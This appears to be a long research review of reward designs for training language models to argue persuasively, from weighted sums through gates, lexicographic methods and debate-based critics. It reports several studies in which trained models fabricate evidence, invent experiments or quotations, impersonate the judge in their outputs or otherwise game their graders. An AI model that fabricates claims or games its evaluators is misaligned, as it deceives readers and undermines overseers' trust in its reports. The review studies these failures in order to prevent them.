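After training, 66.9% of the policy's edits passed all three tests, compared with 54.3% before training and 23.3% for the earlier system with equal weights. But the classifier accepted only 42.2% of the edited arguments, while a version trained on appropriateness alone reached 89.8%. Fewer than a third of that version's edits passed all three tests. Removing any one of the tests also raised the share of accepted arguments, by less than one percentage point for the editing-pattern test and by 34 points for the fluency test.

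The researchers then fed the policy's output back to it for up to 11 rounds. The share of accepted arguments rose by 24 points, while similarity to the original fell by 0.24. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it replaced, but together the edits produced a different argument. Three raters compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality, and the eleventh-round version came first for 82% of them. They preferred it to the first-round version, which was much closer to the original. But the earlier system with equal weights, which strayed even further from the originals, came last for 72% of the arguments, so heavy rewriting alone was not enough to make the raters prefer a version.

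This reward has no term for soundness either. The appropriateness classifier comes closest, because it was trained on labels that include unclear reasoning and deceptive appeals to emotion. But it does not check facts, and an argument can be calm and easy to follow while resting on a false premise.

### Extra terms in persuasion rewards

In the other two systems, persuasion is an explicit goal. He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained RebuttalAgent, a model with 8 billion parameters that drafts researchers' replies to peer reviewers. It writes a profile of the reviewer, plans a strategy and then composes the reply. The reward is

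R = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × response + 0.3 × diversity.

The design uses more than one kind of grader, as supporters of separate scores recommend. A program checks the format, and a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning supplies the other scores. The reasoning score measures how closely the profile and strategy match reference versions. The diversity score is lower for stock phrases and padded lists. He and colleagues added it because a version trained without it answered reviewers with numbered lists of near-identical "actions", which they regard as reward hacking. They illustrate the problem with one example and give no scores for that version.

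The response score covers persuasiveness, clarity and the correct use of evidence. It is the part of the reward that comes closest to measuring soundness, but it combines the use of evidence with persuasiveness before any weight is applied, so a developer could not raise the weight on evidence alone.

To evaluate the replies, the researchers built another model, Rebuttal-RM, which scores attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. None of these dimensions is accuracy, and they differ from the four terms of the reward. (The "soundness" category in the results refers to reviewers' comments about a paper's methods.) On Rebuttal-RM's scale of 0 to 10, RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42, up from 7.96 for the model it started from. People with reviewing experience rated replies to 100 comments and gave the two models averages of 9.57 and 8.50. Removing the response score from the reward lowered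 RebuttalAgent's average on Rebuttal-RM to 8.63, the largest drop among the removals with reported figures. A different set of weights lowered it only to 9.27.

The researchers also trained a version on Rebuttal-RM's scores. Rebuttal-RM rated it slightly higher than RebuttalAgent, at 9.45, but people rated it clearly lower, at 8.96. That is still better than the starting model, but the gap suggests that the policy had learned to suit this particular evaluator, even though the evaluator scored four dimensions separately.

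A reply that He and colleagues present as a success shows why accuracy needs its own score. A reviewer had asked how a certain mathematical space was defined and whether the choice affected performance. RebuttalAgent answered that "we have conducted additional experiments" and described their results. The system only writes text, and nothing in the published example indicates that anyone had run those experiments. To discourage invented results, the researchers had removed comments calling for new experiments from the training data. If the experiments never took place, the reply was persuasive because of a false statement, and no term in the reward would have detected it.

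Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, took a more direct approach to persuasion. Their policy, a model with 3 billion parameters, holds a conversation with another language model and tries to talk it into accepting a claim. It receives a list of likely objections and an estimate of how firmly the other model holds each one. After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, and the researchers combine the answers into a score S between 0 and 1. When agreement rises, the persuasion reward is the share of the remaining distance that the argument covered:

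persuasion = (new S − old S) / (1 − old S).

Moving the listener's agreement from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore earns 0.5, and so does moving it from 0.75 to 0.875. If agreement falls, the researchers divide the drop by the old S instead. The full reward adds four smaller terms, each with a weight of 0.1. Two reward the correct format and tags, and two penalise repetition and excessive length.

With these weights, the reward depends almost entirely on persuasion. The repetition penalty begins when more than 10% of the eight-token sequences in an argument have appeared in earlier turns. A policy trained without the information about objections repeated up to 12% of these sequences from one turn to the next. At that level the penalty is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002, while persuasion alone can contribute anywhere from −1 to 1. Unsurprisingly, that policy's repetition increased late in training. The policy trained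 with the information continued to produce varied arguments, apparently because it had more to talk about.

ToMAP became more persuasive, shifting agreement by an average of 17.5 points on a 100-point scale across three listener models and three sets of topics, compared with 11.8 for the untrained model and 14.6 for the version without the extra information. The listeners were all language models. When people read 100 of the conversations and judged the listener's attitude, their judgments matched the attitude it had reported 78% of the time, but that doesn't show that the arguments would have persuaded those people.

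No term in ToMAP's reward measures whether an argument's reasoning is valid or its premises are true. The prompt tells the policy not to include unverified information, but the policy loses no reward for doing so unless the listener objects. When GPT-4o labelled the techniques in the arguments, it found slightly more evidence after training, and less rhetoric and fewer appeals to authority. Han and colleagues interpret this as a more logical style, but they did not report checking whether the evidence was true.

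## The case for making soundness a condition that must be met

With a weighted sum, enough rhetorical effectiveness can offset a false premise, as the inflated accident figure showed. Supporters of a soundness condition object to any such tradeoff. They want to exclude unsound arguments first, then choose among the rest by effectiveness.

The three arguments from the last section show the appeal of requiring a minimum level of cogency. A was careful but dull (0.9 for cogency, 0.4 for effectiveness), B was stirring but weak (0.3 and 0.95), and C was decent on both (0.6 and 0.6). No weighted sum could select C. If every argument must score at least 0.5 for cogency, B is ruled out and C is chosen because it is more effective than A. Accuracy can have its own threshold, but cogency alone is enough to show how the methods work.

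### A constraint with a multiplier

The oldest method limits an average. The policy maximises its average effectiveness, subject to an average cogency of at least 0.5. Training needs a single number for each argument, so the developer adds the constraint to the reward with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

reward = effectiveness + λ × (cogency − 0.5).

After each batch of arguments, the training program updates the multiplier:

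new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (0.5 − average cogency)).

λ rises while the average cogency score is below 0.5, which gives cogency more weight, and falls once the average is above 0.5, so that training can focus on rhetorical effectiveness. The developer chooses the required level of cogency, and training adjusts λ to reach it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this method to train chatbots to be helpful without being harmful. Their annotators ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. They designed the cost model to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that,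 so they constrained the average cost instead and added an adjustable margin.

Over three rounds of training, with new prompts and labels each time, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the replies more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate weights did worse than the multiplier. But a chatbot can nearly always satisfy a safety constraint by refusing to answer, while an argument generator has no such easy way to be cogent.

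Later researchers have changed most parts of this design. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the constraint to a method that learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model writes.

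### Every argument or only the average

A constraint on average cogency does little for someone who reads only one argument. Under this constraint, the best policy for our three candidates writes B two thirds of the time and A the rest. Its average cogency is exactly 0.5 and its average effectiveness is about 0.77, well above the 0.6 that C would achieve. But two in three readers get B, which is unsound.

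In this example, the multiplier settles at about 0.92, where A and B earn equal rewards and C earns less. This is the same trade-off as in the weighted sum with a cogency weight of 0.48, where A and B tied. The developer no longer has to search for a weight, but training still does not lead to C.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". If one reply has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which is below the limit of zero, so the policy passes even though the second reply is unsafe. They found this problem in a small Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, which had an average cost of −6.92 even though 23% of its replies were over the limit.

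Their remedy is to count only the violations. Applied to arguments, the reward becomes

reward = effectiveness − λ × max(0, 0.5 − cogency).

A gets no credit for exceeding the threshold, so it can't make up for B. B falls short of the threshold by 0.2 and loses to C once λ exceeds 1.75. In Peng and colleagues' method, λ never falls, and it keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as the policy produces violations.

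This raised the share of safe replies from 76.74% to 91.46% for the Llama model, and from 90.58% to 96.08% for the larger Alpaca-7B. Safe RLHF made both models less helpful than they were before training, but this method did not. These results come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training. GPT-4, judging mostly different prompts, rated far fewer replies safe from every model, but it also put the stricter method ahead, by 72.03% to 51.16% for Alpaca and 68.60% to 45.91% for Llama.

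Even the stricter method does not guarantee that every argument will pass, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* constrains the average because enforcing a limit on each sample would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst violation. Peng and colleagues avoid this by penalising the average size of the violations. Their method doesn't guarantee that every reply stays within the limit, but it still prevents good replies from offsetting bad ones.

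### A penalty tested on persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to argument generation in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They state their goal as a constraint but train with a fixed penalty. In their experiment, a language model played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor could identify any claim the list did not support.

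When the researchers rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, the prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six against a juror who was hard to persuade. They then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 types of misconduct that the auditor found, such as false information or threats. Over 200 training steps, the number of types of misconduct per case fell by 56.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 55.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The change in the juror's belief still grew, by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger. Without the penalty, and with a plainer prompt, it had grown by about three quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger.

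The penalty mostly reduced coercion and was less effective against distortion of the facts, possibly because the auditor marked each type of misconduct only as present or absent. After one invented piece of evidence, a second added no further penalty. As in any weighted sum, a fabrication also still raised the total reward if it moved the juror enough, in this case by more than 0.3. The results therefore show that penalising unsound tactics reduces them, but they don't test a true constraint, under which the penalty would have kept growing until the misconduct fell below the chosen level.

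### Gates

A gate removes the trade-off between cogency and effectiveness by acting directly on each argument's reward. In its simplest form, an argument with a cogency of 0.5 or more keeps its effectiveness score as its reward, and any other argument gets zero. The rewards are then 0.4 for A, zero for B and 0.6 for C.

A gate can have several conditions. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 0 or 1 for each rule against a known form of reward hacking, so a single violation reduces the whole reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lets an answer partly meet one essential criterion, but gives it zero if it partly meets two or fails one outright. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a narrower gate as a remedy for padded medical answers. The judge gives no credit for one dimension of an answer if it finds a named failure there, such as a delay to urgent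 care. The dimension scores are still added together, so strength in one can offset failure in another.

In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared training on mathematical proofs with and without a gate. With the gate, a correct proof earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for reasoning quality, as scored by a language model, and an incorrect proof earned nothing. Without it, 34.2% of the incorrect proofs received at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning. The problems usually stated the claim to be proved, so the policy could copy the conclusion and put plausible steps before it. An argument generator could do the same, since its prompt tells it which conclusion to reach.

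The model solved 45.65% of the test problems after training with the hard gate, 41.30% with a version that still gave incorrect proofs some reward, and 39.13% with a plain weighted sum. The test set has only 46 problems, so these percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct proofs. The differences are too small to establish that the hard gate is better.

The simplest way to make a gate open gradually is to multiply cogency by effectiveness. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a paper on discouraging long answers, shows that multiplying has the same effect as a hard gate when the main score is either 0 or 1. When the main score was continuous, hard thresholds did worse than multiplication and made the answers too short.

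*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a smooth gate for a model that answers questions. Its main score, F1, measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, and secondary qualities such as citing evidence earn reward only in proportion to

gate = F1 × 1 / (1 + exp(−F1)).

The full reward is F1 plus the secondary score multiplied by a gate, which is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. *What Broke & Why* claims that the model can no longer trade correctness for secondary points. That is strictly true only for answers that are entirely wrong. At an F1 of 0.5, the secondary score already adds to the reward, so a large enough gain in it can make up for a small loss of correctness.

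Which argument wins depends on the method. In the last row of this table, cogency replaces F1 and effectiveness is the secondary score.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the average, λ = 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Penalty for each argument's shortfall, λ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Hard gate at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cogency × effectiveness | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Cogency + smooth gate × effectiveness | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

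Both soft gates rank B last, as intended. But multiplication doesn't distinguish A from C, and the smooth gate scores A clearly higher because it keeps rewarding cogency above any minimum.

### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic method ranks goals the way a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter and then by the second only to break ties. Among the policies that do best on the first goal, it looks for the one that does best on the second, and so on. *LPPG-RL* (2025) expresses these priorities as constraints and adjusts each training step so that progress on a lower goal does not undo progress on a higher one.

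Applied strictly, this order selects A, because no gain in effectiveness can make up for any loss of cogency. Most developers would want to tolerate some differences in cogency. If every argument above 0.5 counts as equally cogent, the method selects C, as the hard gate does.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) applies the idea with several teachers, each trained from the same starting model on a different reward. A student model writes eight answers to each problem, and the method checks each answer against the goals in order of priority. An answer that fails a check is corrected by the teacher for the first goal it fails, and an answer that passes every check needs no correction. A wrong answer therefore goes to the teacher for correct reasoning, however long it is, and only an answer that has passed the higher checks can go to the teacher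 for conciseness.

The specialist corrects the student by raising or lowering the probability of each possible next token. This correction could work against a more important goal, so the method compares it with the corrections that the higher-ranked specialists would make and removes any part that opposes them. Suppose, in a simplified case with two numbers, that the conciseness specialist proposes the change (3, −1), while the correctness specialist would make the change (0, 2). The second numbers have opposite signs, so the method changes the proposal to (3, 0). The student still learns to be concise, but without the part of the change that would harm correctness.

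Gates appear twice in this study. The conciseness specialist received

reward = correctness × conciseness,

with correctness either 0 or 1, so that it could not profit from short wrong answers. Jang and colleagues also trained a rival model whose scores for reasoning and conciseness counted only when its answer was correct. They tested all the models on three sets of problems from mathematics competitions. The weighted sums in the table normalised each score separately, as GDPO proposes.

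| Model | Correct answers | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| Weighted sum, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Lexicographic method, two specialists | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |

With equal weights, the model's answers shrank from an average of 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and many more of them were wrong. Even a weight of 25 on correctness left the model slightly below the starting model. The gate prevented this loss, and the lexicographic method did better than the gate, mainly on reasoning quality. Its lead in correct answers is about one percentage point, which is uncertain because its three training runs ranged from 74.1% to 75.1% and the gated model had only one run.

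With two specialists, the method hardly ever had to remove an opposing correction, so its effect came mostly from the choice of teacher. With four, removing opposing corrections mattered more, raising the share of the best specialist's accuracy gain that the student kept from 54% to 91%, though with standard errors of 13 and 15 points. The student's scores for checking its work and for efficient reasoning, which ranked lower, ended slightly below where they started.

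These reasoning tasks had known answers and did not involve persuasion. In mathematics, a program can check the top-ranked quality by comparing the final answer with the correct one. An argument about Mill Road would need a judge at the first step, and every later step would depend on the judge's verdict.

### What a condition costs

The most immediate problem with a hard gate is a shortage of training signal. If all eight arguments in a group fail, they all get zero, and the policy can't learn which was closest to passing. When one argument in 20 passes, about two thirds of groups will have no passing argument. A policy that starts out writing weak arguments may therefore improve very slowly or not at all.

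A soft gate helps because it rewards partial progress. Giving the policy a better start also helps. Wei and colleagues first trained some of their models on honest prosecutions written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. With the penalty, types of misconduct then fell by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger, and both became more persuasive than with the penalty alone. Without the penalty, the benefit of the honest examples faded as training went on. Tu and colleagues instead gave the policy solutions to easier parts of each problem during training and withheld them in the test. A developer could similarly supply checked evidence with each topic. Jang and colleagues' method avoids the shortage differently, because a specialist can correct all eight answers even if they are all wrong.

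*EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for proposing scientific ideas, relaxes the order of priority early in training. An idea that meets at least four of the five primary criteria gets a point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea gets a point for every criterion it meets, including four secondary ones, so that the policy has more to learn from. As printed, however, this rule can give a higher score to an idea that meets fewer primary criteria. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7 points, while one that meets all five primary criteria earns only 5.

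Thresholds also encourage text that barely passes. Under the hard gate, an argument with a cogency of 0.51 beats A if it is even slightly more effective, so training pushes the cogency of the policy's arguments down towards the threshold. One remedy is to add a margin, as Dai and colleagues did to their cost limit. Another is to keep rewarding cogency above the threshold, as Tu and colleagues did for reasoning quality. With either remedy, the developer still faces the difficult choice of where to set the threshold. C wins at a threshold of 0.6 but fails at 0.61, and the much less effective A then wins.

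For some prompts, the policy may be unable to meet any useful soundness threshold. If the task is to defend an indefensible claim, every honest attempt falls below the threshold, and a rising multiplier only pushes the policy harder to find an argument the judge will accept, sound or not. The developer would have to let the policy decline the task or argue for a weaker claim.

The judge's mistakes may be the most serious drawback, because a condition magnifies them near the threshold. If the judge gives C a cogency of 0.45 instead of 0.6, a weighted sum with equal weights reduces its reward by 0.075, but a hard gate removes all of it. If the judge gives B 0.55 instead of 0.3, B passes the gate with its full 0.95 for effectiveness and beats both of the others. A strict check on facts would also reject the argument against plastic bottles over a figure that its readers may not have taken literally.

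Such errors are common enough to matter. The cost model of Dai and colleagues classified 95.62% of replies correctly in the first round, but only 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. They collected new labels and retrained it each round, which may help the judge stay accurate as the policy changes. *CARE* adds new rules in response to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tolerates one partial pass, which protects good answers from a single harsh mark. A high-confidence constraint guards against an unlucky sample of test prompts, but not against a judge that consistently mistakes polished arguments for cogent ones, because the same error would recur in a larger sample.

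## The case for an opposing critic or a known answer instead of more scores

Weighted sums, constraints and gates all depend on the judge's scores. If one judge supplies every score, a bias toward polished prose can raise all of them at once, and the policy can exploit that bias however the developer combines the scores. Supporters of the fourth view would therefore give the judge a critic that argues against the text, or reward arguments for leading to an answer the developer already knows.

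### One judge behind several scores

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true quality of the text plus a bias and some random error. Suppose that the same judge scores several qualities q₁, q₂ and so on, with the same bias b each time and a fresh random error e. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is

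R = Σ wₖqₖ + b + Σ wₖeₖ.

With three equal weights and independent random errors of the same typical size, the error in the weighted sum is about 42% smaller than in a single score, but any bias the scores share remains in full. If a confident tone adds 0.2 to every score, it also adds 0.2 to the sum, and this bias would get argument B, the stirring but weak one, past the hard gate. A real judge's bias would differ somewhat between scores, and splitting the reward helps against bias only to the extent of that difference.

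Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked such errors during training on medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each answer against every criterion on a weighted checklist in a single pass. Three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited at regular intervals during training. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. For example, both credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion.

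Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical answers less accurate. The three checking models preferred the trained policy's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but without it they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of the weight in the checklists was for things an answer should contain, and very little was for whether its statements were true. This finding gives the fourth view less support, because a developer could respond by adding a separate accuracy score.

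Adding more judges may not help if they all make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 such answers in the training set, and on new questions, the model trained with that judge stopped naming 98% of the former capitals it had known. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models stopped naming 85% and 95% of these capitals, compared with 0% and 2% when they were trained with an answer key.

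Yue and Vance made the judges very strict so that the policy would learn to abstain. At a more lenient setting, only two of four judges caused a large loss (about 40%). Short factual answers are also much simpler than arguments. Still, a judge that gives low scores to arguments from small numbers of accidents could similarly teach a policy to avoid such arguments on every topic.

The answer key did not make the models much more knowledgeable, either. On new questions, the trained models were no better at choosing when to answer than the untrained model could be by answering each question 32 times and abstaining when its answers disagreed. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

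Someone who favours separate scores can reply that accuracy should have its own grader, such as the program with access to police records. Both sides agree on this, because that program supplies known answers. They disagree about cogency, because no record shows whether an argument's premises are sufficient.

### Why a critic might help

In a debate, two models argue for opposing positions, or one attacks what the other has written, and a judge decides who wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. Its central premise is that a lie is easier to refute than to defend convincingly. If a model writes that Mill Road had eleven collisions when it had two, a critic can give the true number in one sentence, while the model has to explain away the difference. A model trained on the judge's decisions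 should learn to stop inventing figures if it keeps losing debates over them.

An opposing critic helps only if the judge can tell who is right. A critic can also claim that there were two collisions when there were eleven, and a judge without the records may believe it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions another problem from debate theory, which is that obfuscated arguments are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. Refuting a long chain of plausible steps can take more work than writing it.

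In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models read a text and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge that had not seen the text chose between the answers. They made the debaters more persuasive by sampling several responses and keeping the most persuasive, as Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. The judge then became more accurate. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that training a single advocate led readers to accept more wrong answers. Having an opponent may explain the difference, but the models, judges and methods also differed.

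Some of the benefit probably came from the debaters' access to the text. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found weak or no effects in settings without hidden information.

Their own experiment tested such a setting. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison version, the judge saw only the proposer's output. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

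The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. The judge then approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because each such approval rewards a mistake. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. The researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They did not train any model on the verdicts.

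Reedi and colleagues asked whether debaters should aim for persuasion or truth. They kept Khan and colleagues' set-up, in which the judge can't see the text, and evolved the prompts that told a model how to argue. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they replaced the worse half of each family with variations on the better half, except in a family of deliberately inept prompts, where they kept the worse half. In the persuasion version, a prompt rose in the rankings by winning debates, whichever answer it had to defend. In the truth version, pairs of prompts rose together by helping the judge find the correct answer.

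The drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller with the persuasion prompts than with the truth prompts, and the persuasion prompts were often at least as accurate on the new questions. A smaller drop is weak evidence by itself, because prompts that do worse in training have less accuracy to lose, and some of the comparisons used only three to ten questions. In one run, prompts that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.892, but the inept prompts were included and may account for much of that correlation.

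In another run, the rationality prompts led until the deception family overtook them in the last two generations. The deception family had started from instructions such as "You invent data" and "You lie". Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can encourage deceptive strategies.

Carro and colleagues tested the premise on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions and kept the 145 scenarios on which every model answered consistently when the questions were reworded. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their stated opinions. But when GPT-5-chat compared each model's own arguments for the two sides, it usually rated those against the model's stated opinion as clearer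 and more relevant.

The researchers take the first result as support for the premise, but the judge may already have agreed with the debaters. When both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge favoured the same side of a given scenario about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinion, they would win more often when defending it, even if they argued no better. Neither result shows which arguments were sound, but the second is a reason to be cautious about rewarding scores for clarity and relevance, because doing so would have favoured the arguments that did worse in debate.

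### Training a generator against a critic

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported an experiment that trained a policy on the outcome of debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge), one model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles. As the generator, it solved a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. If the share in favour of the generator was r, then

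generator's reward = r, and critic's reward = 1 − r,

before any penalties for format or length. Six favourable verdicts out of eight would earn the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The researchers compared this with both training on the judge's verdict without a critic and training on the correct answers. In the two versions with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

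| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. That gain is only about two percentage points, and it may matter more that the critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't know when to stop training.

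Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

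The researchers also had the judge choose the better of two solutions without a critic, much as in the self-judged tournament of moral arguments. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. This kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that debate training without such restrictions is likely to lead to exploitation of the judge.

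The limits did not make the critic honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them earned more reward, so it learned to attack. It pointed out steps that were really missing, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning and answers, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the replies used capital letters and accusations. This fits the premise only loosely, since training rewarded bluffing on both sides.

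Being able to tell whether a solution was correct was not enough to make a critic persuasive either. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking or defending the solution. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that directly.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a concurrent study with a less favourable result, in which Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. The DeepMind researchers note that the model could already solve most of the easier problems in that study, and they believe this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it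 by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. That may be why the results differ, but the two studies also used different models and problems. For now, whether debate protects the judge seems to depend on details that developers have to get right by trial and error.

### Rewarding arguments for a known answer

The other approach is to score arguments by the conclusion they support. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) built a system that classifies claims as true, false or uncertain. For each claim, a language model writes supporting and attacking arguments, and a scorer rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. The claim starts at a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and attacking ones lower. A fixed formula combines the ratings into a final strength v, also between 0 and 1. The system calls the claim true if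 v is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3 and uncertain in between. It is "neurosymbolic" because neural networks write and rate the arguments and an explicit rule determines the verdict.

In one version, Freedman and colleagues trained the writer with GRPO. The reward for a whole set of arguments depended on v and on the claim's correct label. With their thresholds, the rewards were as follows.

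| Correct label | v below 1/3 | v between 1/3 and 2/3 | v above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 300v − 100 | 300v − 100 | 100 |
| False | 100 | 200 − 300v | 200 − 300v |
| Uncertain | 600v − 100 | 100 | 500 − 600v |

When a claim is true, the writer earns 50 if the arguments give the claim a strength of 0.5, 80 at 0.6, and the full 100 at 2/3 or above. Output that the system can't divide into supporting and attacking arguments earns −1,000.

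The researchers tested the system on two sets of claims, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. The first set has 750 claims, divided equally among the three labels. The second, AVeriTeC, has 1,746 real-world claims. Most of these are false, so the figures for AVeriTeC are averages of the accuracy for each label. The trained scorer in this table is the version that did best on a separate validation set.

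| System | First set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Model answers directly, trained with GRPO on the labels | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Untrained writer, untrained scorer | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained writer, untrained scorer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Untrained writer, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained writer, trained scorer | 66.8% | 45.8% |

In this experiment, rewarding the writer for correct verdicts improved accuracy by only 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points. Training the scorer on the same kind of known answers helped much more, and combining the trained scorer with the trained writer slightly lowered both results.

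The system can also reward unsound arguments. The writer can raise the strength of a true claim by inventing a statistic in its favour or by making the attacking arguments weak. Either tactic earns the full reward if the scorer's ratings then bring v to 2/3. The system did not look up external evidence for the arguments, and Freedman and colleagues leave it to future work to have people compare arguments from before and after training. A reader can see how the system reached its verdict, because the verdict follows exactly from the arguments and their ratings, but the arguments themselves may still be false.

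### Disputes without an answer key

Freedman and colleagues removed statements of opinion from the material for their first test set, partly by excluding any that contained the word "should". This rule would have excluded "The council should lower the limit on Mill Road". Many disputes about policy and values are over claims like this one. People can agree on the number of collisions and the length of the delay but still disagree about how much delay is acceptable for safety.

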